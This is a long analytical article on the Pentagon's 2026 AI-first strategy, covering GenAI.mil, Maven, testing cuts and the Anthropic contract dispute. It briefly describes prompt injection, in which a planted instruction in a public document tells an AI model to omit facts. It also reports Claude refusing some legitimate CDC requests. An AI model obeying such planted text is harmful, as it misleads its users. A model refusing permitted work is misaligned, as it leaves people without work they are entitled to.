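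The memo also gave each service chief and combatant commander 30 days to name someone to lead the integration of AI. It directed the Pentagon's cost assessment office to review funding for any exercise that makes no meaningful use of AI or autonomous systems.

### The seven pace-setting projects

Hegseth wanted the pace-setting projects to show the rest of the department how fast it could work. In *Written Statement for the Record*, Stanley (2026) explained that the Pentagon's ordinary "programs of record," which have an established place in the budget, are good at operating at scale but not at moving quickly. He took Project Maven as the model for the new projects. Maven began in 2017 with the single problem of analysts spending sixteen-hour days looking for threats in drone video. Its engineers sat with the analysts while they built the software. Each pace-setting project has one accountable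 leader and a partner organization, and reports monthly to the deputy secretary and to Michael.

Three of the projects are about fighting. Swarm Forge brings elite units and technology companies together to test ways of fighting with and against AI. Its public work so far has been on groups of drones. Agent Network develops AI agents to help commanders manage battles, from planning a campaign to carrying out the "kill chain," the steps from finding a target to striking it. Ender's Foundry uses data from live exercises to build simulations in which people and machines can practice together and develop new tactics.

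Two of the projects concern intelligence. With Open Arsenal, Hegseth wants to turn technical intelligence about foreign equipment into weapons "in hours not years." Engineers might change a drone's software or a jammer's settings that quickly, but no factory can build a new missile in hours. Project Grant would move deterrence from "static postures and speculation to dynamic pressure with interpretable results." That probably means using AI to judge how an opponent reacts to each American move and choosing the next move accordingly. Stanley told Congress only that the intelligence projects break down barriers between military data and intelligence data, which fall under different laws.

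The remaining two, GenAI.mil and Enterprise Agents, support the department's office work. Enterprise Agents is to produce a playbook for building and running agents quickly and securely.

Forecast International pointed out that parts of the department were already pursuing agents for battle management and AI-supported simulation. Indo-Pacific Command co-leads Agent Network and Project Grant, and Stanley said the CDAO was supplying money and technical help for tools the command was already developing, including one for supply decisions. Supporting promising tools is a sensible use of a priority project, but it makes it harder to tell later what the strategy itself achieved.

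Hegseth also gave every service, combatant command and defense agency 30 days to name at least three projects of its own to follow the seven. The CDAO ranks them all by speed and impact.

### Data, waivers and metrics

A model can't help a planner much without access to the records he works with. In his Texas speech, Hegseth said that "data hoarding is now a national security risk" (Lopez, 2026, *‘SWAT Team’ Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*). He gave the services and agencies 30 days to send the CDAO catalogs of their data and how to access it. He also let the CDAO order the release of any department data to a cleared user with a valid purpose. An office that refuses a CDAO request has seven days to justify the refusal to Michael.

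The department had already demanded such catalogs in May 2021, so Hegseth was partly enforcing an order more than four years old. In a companion memo, he split up Advana, the department's main data platform. According to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*, one part now focuses on financial records and audits, while a new War Data Platform supplies AI agents and other applications.

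Catalogs help people find data, but the data may still be hard to use. Courtney (2026), in *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, gives the example of a Navy model trained on sonar recordings, which the Army would have to retrain on its own data before using. If the Army labels and stores its data differently, engineers have to convert the data first, even when it has been ordered released. Courtney, a Navy lieutenant who studied how each service buys AI, considers common labeling standards the most useful remedy.

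Hegseth ordered Michael to set up a monthly Barrier Removal Board to deal with the department's own rules. The board, which he called a "barrier removal SWAT team" in his speech, may waive any requirement that does not come from a statute and take other obstacles to higher officials for an immediate decision. For example, if department policy required a second security review of a working model that another service had already reviewed, a program manager could ask the board to waive the second review and might have an answer within weeks.

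Courtney criticizes the board for dealing with such obstacles one at a time, after they have already caused a delay. If the services routinely accepted each other's approvals, the manager would not need a waiver. The board could still help bring that about, since a rule it has to waive every month is a good candidate for abolition. It is unclear how many requirements the board has waived so far, or which ones.

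Hegseth also wanted future funding for AI projects to depend mainly on how much people use each system and how it affects their mission, both of which the CDAO is to measure. This could protect a small team with a popular tool from a better-connected rival, and it gives the department a reason to shut down tools that nobody uses.

However, usage is much easier to count than impact, and even the usage figures for GenAI.mil vary. In statements for the same hearing on 14 May, Stanley said it had over 1.2 million users, while Michael said over 1.4 million. Stanley also reported more than 60,000 agents, although three weeks earlier Nextgov had reported an official's figure of over 100,000. Different dates or definitions may explain the gaps. If such counts are to decide budgets, the department needs to define what it is counting. A manager whose budget depends on log-ins also has a reason to encourage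 log-ins whether or not they help anyone.

The memo also changes what the department means by "responsible AI." Hegseth rejected what he called social ideology in models, told the CDAO to set benchmarks for objectivity within 90 days, and ordered "any lawful use" terms in AI contracts. Forecast International doubted that a model can meet a strict standard of objective truth on open-ended questions, because it learns from what people have written. The CDAO can test whether a model gets a missile's range right, but it will find it much harder to test whether a model is right that a foreign government is bluffing.

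### The 30-day rule

The memo's most exact promise is that the latest models will be in use within 30 days of public release. Hegseth told the CDAO to arrange this with suppliers and to make it a main criterion in choosing what to buy. Thirty days is very fast by the department's past standards. Microsoft needed 18 months to put GPT-4 on the government's top-secret cloud, according to Forecast International, though top-secret systems are much harder to supply than GenAI.mil.

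Hegseth said in his January speech that Grok would join GenAI.mil "later this month," but it went live on 31 August, seven months late.

ChatGPT opened to staff on the same day, 203 days after its announcement. The security checks partly excuse the delay, but staff had no OpenAI model on the platform during that time, so for them the department missed the 30-day target by months.

Updates to a model already on the platform are a fairer test of the rule. Gemini 3.1 Pro took eight weeks, nearly twice the 30-day limit, but staff had already been using a preview for several weeks, so some may have had the model within 30 days or soon after.

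GPT-5.4 Terra was at least two months old when ChatGPT Mil launched with it, since Defense One (2026) had described ChatGPT 5.4 as OpenAI's latest model in June. The companies released newer generations of models after the launch, but the department does not seem to have said which versions staff could use.

The launch of GPT-5.6, the next version, also shows a weakness in how Hegseth framed the rule. OpenAI at first gave the model to only about 20 organizations because the government had asked it to limit the launch, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, an article on the website of the education company DeepLearning.AI. Hegseth's 30 days begin with public release, so when the government asks a company to hold a model back, it also postpones the department's deadline. GenAI.mil could then meet the rule with a model that the company had finished months before.

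Security approval is the main obstacle to meeting the rule regularly. Courtney found that all three military departments routinely take three to six months or longer to authorize a system. An Army team may have to get approval twice, because approval for the office network does not cover a disconnected computer in the field.

The department appears to have become faster at contracting. Stanley told Congress that the CDAO now awards some flexible contracts, called other transaction agreements, in as little as 45 days, down from years. He was describing the best case rather than the average.

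### The first demonstrations

Hegseth gave each project six months, until 9 July 2026, for a first demonstration by the people who would use its results. This was easy for GenAI.mil, since over a million people had already used it. Of the other projects, Swarm Forge has the clearest public record.

Its first event took place on 8 January, the day before Hegseth signed the memo that set the deadline. The military flew armed drones at Camp Blanding in Florida. One operator commanded three types of drone, which shared a communication system and struck their targets, including an inflatable tank, almost at once. An official told DefenseScoop (2026) that it was the "first-ever kinetic drone swarm on U.S. soil," meaning a swarm that carried weapons.

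Swarm Forge then moved quickly. On 16 March the CDAO invited companies to compete, asking for a five-page paper and a one-page chart by 17 April (CDAO, *Swarm Forge Prototype Project*, 2026). DefenseScoop (2026) reported that the department planned to test the companies' swarms in June at an event called Crucible. Lockheed Martin says it took part that month and showed software for attack and defense.

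The project went from an invitation to a field event in about three months, which is quick for the Pentagon, and beat the July deadline. It is less clear whether the event met Hegseth's condition that the future users demonstrate the software. We can't tell from a company's account of its own software whether soldiers flew the drones, how often the software failed, or whether any unit wanted to keep it.

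Outsiders can't easily tell whether the other five projects met the deadline. In mid-May Stanley said the CDAO had launched all seven, and he offered to brief members of Congress on each in more detail. Open Arsenal and Project Grant deal with intelligence, so the department may have held their demonstrations in private. There is less reason to keep Enterprise Agents secret, and a public demonstration of an agent that processes invoices, for example, would show other offices what they could copy.

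### The dispute over testing

Hegseth listed "test and evaluation and certification" among the barriers to rapid fielding, along with contracting and hiring. In Texas he said the department now treats such barriers as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences." He had already reduced the department's capacity for independent testing. In May 2025 he ordered staff cut by about half, to 46 people, at the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which checks whether weapons and other systems work under realistic conditions.

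This is the most serious objection to the strategy. If the department adopts more AI systems and replaces their models every month or two, it has more to test, because a new version can fail where the old one worked. The testing office's manual requires the government to use test data that the contractor did not use in training, since a model may do well on familiar examples and badly on new ones. Somebody has to collect and label that data for every kind of task. With half the people, the office can either examine fewer systems or examine each less thoroughly.

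Some of the concern comes from Hegseth's own party. Senator Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, chairs a subcommittee of the Senate Armed Services Committee. In May, she said the Pentagon was combining AI-driven targeting with autonomous munitions at a pace that Directive 3000.09, the department's policy on autonomous weapons, "was not designed to contemplate," according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*.

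The department replies that much of the testing bureaucracy was duplication. When Hegseth cut the office, he said a review had found redundant and nonessential work there that slowed the delivery of good equipment. The services also have their own test organizations. In the January memo, he proposed to learn from "continuous field experimentation" instead, with operators trying a tool and reporting back within days. Stanley has argued that combat has already shown that the department's AI works.

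The complaint about duplication has some merit. In Courtney's example, the Air Force has certified an AI system that predicts faults in aircraft engines, and the Navy wants to adapt it for ship turbines. The Navy's testers would start again, with no obligation even to read the Air Force's results. If they accepted the evidence on the parts that had not changed and tested only what was different about ships, the Navy would have its system months earlier and lose very little safety.

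But the services can rely on each other's tests only if they agree on what counts as good evidence. Each now sets its own sample sizes, statistical methods and thresholds for acceptable risk. The testing office wrote the manual that comes closest to a common standard, so cutting its staff seems at odds with the aim of ending duplicate testing.

Field experiments also find some faults more easily than others. Staff who use a chatbot every day will soon notice that it invents regulation numbers. A field trial is much less likely to reveal that an enemy could fool a targeting model by painting a pattern on a truck, because nobody in the trial is trying to fool it. Independent testers deliberately look for that kind of failure. The department could reasonably release office tools after a short check and reserve its independent testers for systems that help find or strike targets, but Hegseth's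 memo does not make that distinction.

### What the memo cannot waive

The Barrier Removal Board has no power over acts of Congress. President Trump signed the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2026, the annual defense policy law, on 18 December 2025, three weeks before Hegseth signed his memo. Courtney reviews the act's AI provisions.

Section 1512 gave the department 180 days, until mid-June 2026, to write a policy on the security and governance of its AI systems. The policy must cover attacks specific to AI, such as tampering with a model or hiding instructions in the text it reads. For example, an opponent could plant an instruction in a public document for any AI model to omit certain facts. If a GenAI.mil user uploads the document, the model may omit those facts. Section 1513 requires a framework of security standards for AI, which the department must build into its existing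 cybersecurity rules, including those for contractors.

Section 1533 bears most directly on the dispute over testing. It required the department to set up a team by June 2026 to assess AI models and oversee their use. The team has to write performance standards, testing procedures, security requirements, and principles for ethical use. Other sections require protected environments where staff can experiment with AI, a steering committee on the future of AI, and AI content in the yearly cybersecurity training. It is unclear how much of this the department has done.

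Hegseth therefore cannot eliminate testing, but he has considerable discretion over it. The team that writes the procedures works for him, so his own department decides how demanding they will be. Directive 3000.09 and the testing manual are department policies rather than statutes, so the board could in principle waive parts of them. Courtney is worried about a more practical problem, which is that program managers have to meet both Hegseth's deadlines and Congress's requirements, and neither the memo nor the act tells them how to do so within their own service.

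Congress can tighten the requirements through the act for fiscal 2027, which it was still working on in early December 2026.

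## Stanley's case for decision superiority

Hegseth wants the department to adopt AI faster. Stanley, who has to carry out the strategy, talks more about what the AI is for. He wants commanders to make better and faster decisions than their opponents. He thinks the models are the smaller part of the job.

Stanley has worked on the problem for years. He ran Project Maven in 2021 and 2022 and was then chief data officer for the Pentagon's intelligence office until 2024, according to *Cameron Stanley*, his official CDAO biography. He returned in January 2026 from Amazon Web Services, now one of the eight suppliers for the classified networks.

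### Where the term comes from

Joint Vision 2020, a paper the Joint Chiefs of Staff published in 2000 on the future of the armed forces, defined decision superiority as "better decisions arrived at and implemented faster than an opponent can react." By this definition, a headquarters that halves its planning time gains no superiority if the plan is wrong or if the enemy has cut its own time by more. The Joint Chiefs also warned that better information would not lead to better decisions unless the forces also changed their organization, training and methods of command.

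Defense officials took up the idea again in the 2010s as part of the "third offset." An offset strategy uses technology to make up for an opponent's greater numbers. In Stanley's account, nuclear weapons were the first offset, and stealth and precision-guided weapons were the second. Defense Secretary Ash Carter then looked for a third and found it in the question "How do you get better decisions faster than your adversary?" Stanley simplifies the history a little, because Carter's predecessor, Chuck Hagel, started the search in 2014, and Carter's deputy, Robert Work, set up Project Maven in April 2017, three months after Carter left office.

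Stanley uses the term "decision advantage" in his speeches and in his 14 May 2026 testimony to Congress. The Biden administration had already used it in the subtitle of its 2023 AI strategy. The department used "decision superiority" in its release on the May agreements, and Michael uses it too, but Stanley does not appear to. The two terms mean practically the same thing.

### What Maven got wrong at first

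Stanley gave his fullest account of Maven's history at AIPCon, the customer conference of Palantir, which builds the Maven software. DVIDS's *CDAO discusses capabilities and CJADC2 at AIPCon* (2026), the military's record of the talk, dates it to 13 March. Stanley praised Palantir to a friendly audience but spent much of his ten-minute talk on a failure.

Maven's founders believed that troops would do better with AI. For analysts watching drone video, they built image-recognition models that could pick out cars and people. Stanley considers these models among the best possible at the time, and his team installed them wherever it could.

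Then the team ran an exercise called Scarlet Dragon with the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps. Stanley showed his audience a photograph of the operations center, which had whiteboards, still pictures and a large screen of PowerPoint slides. People were receiving the models' detections but had no quick way to use them. Stanley concluded that "the real issue is workflow," because Maven had helped the analyst, "one individual in the entire chain," while everyone after the analyst worked as before.

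At AIPCon, Stanley said the team had rejected its hypothesis, but in his testimony to Congress he called it "correct but insufficient." Both accounts can be true, because the models found objects in video faster than people could but did not make the whole headquarters faster.

His solution is to improve the technology and the way people work at the same pace, which he compares to two linked flywheels. If Maven can recommend an aircraft for a strike before the air staff has agreed to take requests that way, someone will read the recommendation off the screen and phone it in. The engineers therefore have to know which changes a unit is ready for. He said it took seven years to connect the systems and get this right.

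Such work needs continuity, and the department may be losing some. Experts quoted in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) said that the military and Congress need to know who is accountable for programs like Maven. In late November, Pentagon spokespeople would not confirm who was running Maven. An anonymous source said that Colonel Molly Solsbury, who seems to have taken over only in August, no longer held the post. The department is also turning Maven into a program of record, which should give it steadier funding. Stanley has blamed such programs for delivering tools that were already obsolete, so he will have to show that Maven can become one and still change quickly.

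### Nine questions and one missile launcher

At AIPCon, Stanley presented nine questions to ask before bringing AI into any process. He joked that he needed nine because DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, has nine. He read only some of them aloud, but Flecto's *Multi-Domain AI*, an unofficial transcript with notes, lists them all.

Suppose a drone films a truck-mounted missile launcher leaving a shed, and a targeting officer expects it to drive off within the hour. She could work through Stanley's questions, slightly reworded here, as follows:

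1. *What is the decision?* Whether to strike this launcher before it moves, and with what. "Find more launchers" would be the wrong answer, because that is a task for a model and leaves nobody with anything to decide.
2. *How do people make it today?* An analyst pastes a still image into a slide and types the coordinates into a second system. A colleague checks the site against the list of places the military may not strike. A lawyer reviews the case, while an operations officer phones around for an aircraft with enough fuel and a suitable bomb.
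3. *Which part should go faster?* The retyping and the search for an aircraft. She may want to leave the identification and the legal review alone, since a decoy can look very much like a real launcher from the air.
4. *What data does the decision require?* The launcher's position and the time of the last sighting, the no-strike list, any civilians or friendly troops nearby, and the location, fuel and weapons of each aircraft within reach.
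5. *How will the data arrive?* If the no-strike list comes by email once a day, it will not include the clinic that opened this morning. Engineers have to connect the list directly or at least display its date.
6. *How will the user work with the data?* On one screen. In Stanley's demonstration, three clicks turned a detection into an entry on a digital target board. The software then ranked the available weapons by criteria such as fuel and time to target.
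7. *How much human work does this save?* Several people no longer copy the same coordinates. She should count any time saved on checking separately, because a shorter check may be a worse one.
8. *How will she measure success?* The minutes from sighting to strike are easy to record. She also needs to know how many of the launchers were real and what else the strikes hit.
9. *What is the plan for improving it?* If pilots keep finding decoys, the engineers need to hear about it within days. Until they have fixed the model, the commander needs a rule for when to ignore it.

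An image-recognition model matters in only a few of these answers. Most of the work is finding out who waits for whom and which database is out of date. Stanley's method is useful in practice because an officer who had only asked for a better model would have missed this work.

However, the nine questions leave out what happens if the decision is wrong and who is accountable for it. A careful planner will consider this when deciding how to measure success, but a hurried one could measure only the minutes saved.

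The gap matters more because of how Stanley likes to develop software. GovConWire's *War Dept Shifting From AI Strategic Enablement to Delivery Focus, Says CDAO* (2026) reported that in a speech on 18 March he advised against waiting for a perfect tool. His teams first aim for about an 80 percent solution and give it to troops, whose feedback is "usually very aggressive." They then fix it and repeat. This is a good way to build a target board, but it has the same weakness as Hegseth's field experiments, since users may act on a targeting model's mistakes before they notice them. Stanley neither called an 80 percent solution good enough for strikes nor set a higher standard for them.

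### The figures from the war with Iran

Stanley's main evidence is Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran that began in February 2026. In his May testimony, he said Maven and the War Data Platform, the department's store of shared military data, had within weeks "enabled U.S. forces to strike upwards of 13,000 targets." He also said they had cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds." Later in the statement, he said the time to synchronize targeting in Central Command's region, which includes Iran, had fallen from weeks to hours.

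The two claims about time concern different tasks. The seconds presumably refer to one step for one target, such as moving a detection onto the target board or getting a ranked list of weapons. They can't cover everything from sighting to strike, because in the AIPCon demonstration the best-placed weapon needed more than four minutes to reach the target. Synchronizing means deciding which forces will hit which targets and in what order, so that two aircraft don't bomb the same building or fly into the path of a missile. Many people in several headquarters have to agree on this, and cutting the time it takes from weeks to hours would arguably be the greater achievement. Stanley did not define either measure or describe the method behind it.

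He compared the campaign with Iraq and Afghanistan, where analysts searched drone footage by hand. For much of those wars, American forces were looking for insurgents who hid among civilians, and finding one could take weeks of watching. An air campaign against a state has many fixed targets, such as bases, radars and factories, which planners may have studied for years. The type of war therefore probably explains some of the difference in speed.

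The figure of 13,000 targets is also hard to interpret. Stanley did not say how many of them Maven found, or how many American forces could have struck without it. American aircraft hit thousands of targets in the first weeks of the 1991 Gulf War, when planners had nothing like Maven. The total also depends on how many aircraft and bombs are available and on what the president allows. The number of strikes doesn't show how many hit what the commander meant to hit.

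Maven had over 50,000 users by May, from troops in the field to the president. Stanley said the number of users had quadrupled and the amount of AI data consumed each day had increased eightfold, but he didn't say over what period. These figures are reasonable evidence that commanders found the system useful, since staff in a war are unlikely to keep using software that slows them down.

However, these figures cover only the American side, and decision superiority also depends on what the opponent can do. Stanley did not estimate how quickly Iranian commanders reacted. He did report that Iranian drones and missiles attacked commercial data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain early in the war. An opponent that decides more slowly than Maven's users can still try to destroy the computers such systems run on.

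### The War Data Platform

Maven can show a commander only what is in a database. Suppose one system lists forty missiles on a ship and another lists thirty-two, because the crew fired eight yesterday and nobody has updated the first system. A planner who sees both numbers has to call the ship to find out which is right. The War Data Platform is supposed to determine which record is authoritative, and Stanley calls it the "single source of truth" for warfighting and intelligence.

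During the war, the platform's team made several logistics and personnel systems share data in both directions, including GATES, which tracks cargo and passengers on military flights, and TRAC2ES, which is used to arrange the evacuation of patients. A one-way feed lets a planner see that a pallet of spare parts is in Germany. If she changes its destination, a two-way feed also lets staff at the air terminal see the change.

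Stanley told a conference in September that the war had also shown the need for a better view of the department's munitions stocks (Edwards, 2026, *Cameron Stanley*). Maven could therefore recommend a missile for a target while senior leaders still had trouble seeing how many were left. Stanley took this as a reason to expand Maven's role. It now also handles data on supply chains, readiness and budgets, and he wants to connect information that staff sections have kept apart.

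Public evidence on the quality of the data is limited. In September, auditors gave the War Data Platform a clean opinion on its financial controls, according to Newsroom America. This means the controls worked over the period the auditors examined, which is useful for a department that hopes to pass a full audit by 2028. It does not show whether the platform records the right number of missiles for each ship.

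### From the office to the command post

After presenting the Epic Fury figures, Stanley told Congress that whether such technology works was settled and that the question now was how to extend it to "over three million users." That is roughly the number of people who can use GenAI.mil. Maven has about 50,000 users, and its success in a war is not evidence that a chatbot will help the other 2.95 million people.

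The war did not even test the models on GenAI.mil. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, point out that Central Command used Claude through Maven during Epic Fury, and GenAI.mil has never offered Claude. Maven's users also had a shared picture of the war, live data, and engineers who had studied their work, whereas a typical GenAI.mil user has a chat window and the files she uploads.

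Stanley does offer some more direct links. He told Congress that agents on GenAI.mil give "real-time guidance on the law of armed conflict" and help staff search federal statutes in the U.S. Code. A young officer could ask an agent when a bridge that civilians use counts as a military target, and get the rule in seconds instead of looking through a manual. But he is not allowed to type classified details of an actual bridge into an unclassified system. The agent can help him learn the rule and ask a lawyer a better question, but the lawyer still has to apply the rule to the facts.

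The operations order that the XVIII Airborne Corps wrote with GenAI.mil is a better example. An order tells troops what to do, so writing one involves both office work and command decisions. If the corps can finish an order months earlier, its commander can base it on newer information or compare more than one plan.

He also hopes staff will learn to improve their own procedures. In his March speech he said people with very little coding experience were building agents and finding ways to improve their work that were "blowing our minds." Some used the agents to write memos, and others combined four sources of unclassified data in one dashboard. A clerk who has mapped her own process well enough to automate it has answered several of Stanley's nine questions, even if she has never heard of them. She might plausibly be quicker to spot problems in a targeting process later, but Stanley gave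 no example of this.

GenAI.mil's launch looked more like Maven's first attempt than its second. The department gave everyone a general tool and ordered them to use it, without starting from a particular decision, and the CDAO promised a culture change that would "dominate the digital battlefield." The GenAI.mil Task Force, whose engineers watch a unit at work before they build anything for it, is much closer to Stanley's method. But Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026) still described the job of Stanley's office in November as "putting SI tools in the hands of warfighters" ("SI" is the administration's new term for AI), which is nearly the wording of the hypothesis he had rejected in March.

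The link may become stronger. Edwards reported in July that Stanley wanted to take GenAI.mil to higher classification levels, where an officer could ask about the actual bridge. The department had also just announced the start of Agent Network, its battle-management project. The CDAO plans to deploy the first targeting agents within the project's first year. These agents could affect command decisions directly, but they would work through command systems and would not need GenAI.mil. For now, GenAI.mil helps commanders mainly by speeding up staff work they are waiting for.

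### "Unilateral disarmament"

In September 2026, the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies made new commitments as part of a proposed slowdown in AI development. Experts assessed the proposed slowdown in the Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026). The Pentagon objected that a slower pace would give America's opponents a chance to gain ground, according to the Hungarian newspaper Népszava's *A Pentagon szerint nemzetbiztonsági érdek, hogy az USA megnyerje az AI-versenyt* (2026). A week later, Graham reported Stanley's version of the objection, that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach."

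Stanley argues that the side that decides better and faster wins, and that AI makes this possible. A country that stopped improving its AI while its rival continued would therefore lose its lead. He sees China as the main rival, and told Congress that experts estimated the Chinese state had invested $150–300 billion in energy and computing for AI over recent decades.

Calling a slowdown "disarmament" is an exaggeration, since the department would keep every model it has. It would be more like a freeze on new weapons. The word "unilateral" matters more, because Stanley's worry would be reasonable if American companies slowed down alone, but not if China joined them and each side could verify the other's slowdown. He could raise the separate objection that such an agreement, which would be very difficult to reach, may be impossible.

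His own account of Maven also weakens the argument. The team had excellent models early on but gained little from them until it had spent years repairing workflows and connecting data. If those problems still cause most of the delay, the department could go a year without new models and still speed up its commanders' decisions by building munitions databases and two-way feeds. China's military could use the year in the same way, so the department would not necessarily gain on it.

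Stanley could reply that the models have changed since 2017. An image-recognition model then could only mark a truck in a video, but a current frontier model can write the software that connects two databases, so better models now shorten the repair work too. In cyber operations, the model's ability may also matter more than the workflow around it. These are good reasons to worry about falling behind in particular fields, but the department would not necessarily lose its advantage with every slowdown.

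## The case for firmer limits and more disclosure

Hegseth and Stanley's arguments are mainly about how fast the department should adopt AI. Their critics want to know who sets the limits on its use and how people outside the department can check them. Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), a Massachusetts Democrat, put these questions to Hegseth in a letter on 6 July. Amos Toh and Emile Ayoub had made a similar case in March in *The Military's Use of AI, Explained* (2026), published by the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University. These critics want Congress and the public to see the terms on which the department buys AI, and they want laws to cover the most dangerous uses, but none of them asks the department to give up AI.

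### Contracts that outsiders have not read

Warren complained that the department had disclosed almost nothing about its agreements with the eight companies, except that they allow "lawful operational use" on classified networks. She had already asked about contract limits in March. She also pointed out that when the department announced the agreements, its only evidence of success with AI was how much its staff used it.

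She asked for the full text of all eight contracts, including changes either side had proposed during negotiations. She wanted to know whether every company had the same terms, and whether the department had offered any of them wording it had refused Anthropic. She also asked how the department picks a model for a task, whether it first compares the accuracy of different companies' models, and how it checks targets that AI suggests.

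Warren asked why the department had chosen Reflection, a start-up that had not yet publicly released a model, and what criteria it had used. She also asked whether any official had discussed the award with Donald Trump Jr., the president's son, or his representatives. She did not claim that anyone had, and the only source she cited on the point was a newspaper article about Reflection's plans for a data center in South Korea. The department has a plausible reason to want an American supplier of open-weight models, but that does not explain why it chose one with no model to test.

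Warren gave Hegseth until 20 July to reply, and it is unclear whether he did. The department has good reasons to hide which unit uses which model, but these reasons hardly apply to a contract clause on surveillance or autonomous weapons. OpenAI published such clauses from its contract in February, and members of Congress can read sensitive passages in private.

### What "lawful" allows

Many phone apps record where their users go, and data brokers buy and resell the records. The police generally need a warrant to get a person's location history from a phone company, but the military can buy similar records from a broker without one. According to the Brennan Center for Justice, the internal rules of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence do not meaningfully restrict these purchases.

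The military was buying this data before it had large language models, but AI makes the data much easier to use. A phone that is at one address every night probably belongs to someone who lives there. If it is also at a clinic on Tuesdays and a protest on Saturday, an analyst can learn a lot about its owner in a few hours. Software can do the same for a whole city and add what people post on social media. It can also misinterpret what people say, for instance by treating a joke as a threat.

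This is the main reason Warren thinks a standard of "all lawful use" could allow serious violations of civil liberties. She somewhat confusingly calls the purchased data "incidental collection," a term intelligence officials normally use for Americans' messages that they pick up while spying on foreigners, but her point about purchases doesn't depend on the label.

The department told OpenAI that it considers mass domestic surveillance illegal and had no plans for it. That is reassuring only if both sides mean the same thing by the term. An official could sincerely promise never to conduct mass surveillance and still think that searching a database the department has legally bought doesn't count.

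### What Directive 3000.09 requires

No American law forbids lethal autonomous weapons, which, once activated, can choose and attack a target without further human action. The main rule is the department's own Directive 3000.09, whose current version dates from 25 January 2023.

The directive requires designers to make sure commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." Senior officials must review an autonomous weapon against this standard before approving it. The directive also calls for training and for rigorous testing under realistic conditions.

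The directive does not require a person to approve each shot. Suppose a commander sends a drone to patrol an area ten kilometers across for two hours and attack any radar truck it finds. The drone finds one and fires, though no person has seen that truck. The commander did choose the area, the time and the type of target, and the Brennan Center for Justice points out that this broader human input may satisfy the directive. Because the standard is only "appropriate," the reviewers decide whether that input is enough, and they could reject it if, say, refugees use the roads there.

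Some flexibility makes sense, because a ship under attack by dozens of missiles may not have time for a sailor to approve each interceptor. But outsiders cannot tell what limits the reviewers apply, so Warren asked how the department decides what is appropriate. She also asked whether it plans to change the directive, which Hegseth could do without a vote in Congress.

A 2024 White House memorandum set further safeguards for AI in national security, including tests for privacy risks. Agencies may waive any safeguard that would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations," and an agency short on time can probably argue that almost any test would do so.

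### How "any lawful use" became the standard term

The department was already demanding that Anthropic accept "all lawful uses" of Claude before Hegseth's January memo. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) traces the demand to talks in the autumn of 2025 about putting Claude on GenAI.mil. Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. During the talks, the department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions. The company gave up most of them but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. By January 2026, its rules for the department allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence.

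In a memo of 9 January, Hegseth extended the demand to every contract for AI services and gave officials 180 days, until 8 July, to comply, according to The New American's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute Further Exposes Government Push for Autonomous Weapons and AI Surveillance*. He also told them to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications."

Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable." Then he gave Anthropic three days to accept the term. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential.

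Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump and Hegseth announced their measures against the company, and OpenAI reached an agreement with the department. The eight agreements announced on 1 May, two months before Hegseth's deadline, included a version of the term.

### What Anthropic asked for

Anthropic gave a different reason for each of its two limits. It thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could have grave consequences, though a better model might change that judgment. On surveillance, Amodei argued that existing law "was not written to address" what AI makes possible, and that Claude might gather more information about Americans than its user intended.

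He also repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier if it wanted one. Anthropic could not see what the department typed into Claude and had no technical means of enforcing its limits on a model the department had installed. It was therefore asking for a promise that it would have had great difficulty checking.

### The department's reply

Hegseth accused Anthropic of wanting "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military." The accusation came in an angry social media post, but it reflects a serious argument about democracy. Voters choose the president and Congress, the Senate confirms the secretary of defense, and judges can stop him if he breaks the law, but nobody elected Amodei. His two conditions may be reasonable, but his successor could add a third, perhaps against helping a particular ally, or drop both to win a contract. With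 eight suppliers, officers might have to follow eight sets of private rules on top of the law.

Joel Thayer made this case in a response to the California ruling from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration. He accepted that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but argued that it can't build itself into military systems and then keep "a private veto over lawful operations."

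The department also worries about how the limits would affect combat. Michael told the court that, at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders said the department would have to call the company and ask for an exception to go beyond one of the limits. An officer whose base is under attack by a drone swarm might want a model to direct the defenses without waiting for his approval each time. He would have seconds to decide, and would first need to know whether Anthropic's lawyers considered this autonomous warfare.

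In January an Anthropic executive asked a contractor about Claude's part in a sensitive operation abroad, reportedly the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael took the question as a sign that the company might disable its software. Anthropic suggested that he had misunderstood, and Amodei assured the department that the company did not object to Claude's use in the operation.

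A model can also refuse a task because of its training, even when the contract allows it. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude turned down some legitimate requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, but a military planner in the middle of an operation couldn't wait for a fix.

The best-supported of the department's practical worries is that an over-cautious model will refuse legitimate requests. An "any lawful use" clause does little about this, because the model will refuse the same requests with or without the clause. The department can protect itself by testing the model on realistic military tasks and keeping a second model ready.

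The democratic argument, that elected officials should set the limits, is harder to answer, and the critics can accept most of it. To set those limits, Congress needs to know what the contracts permit and must pass laws where none exist. The department wants only the law to limit its use of AI, but there is little law on autonomous weapons and purchased data, and the department has withheld the contract terms that would help Congress write some.

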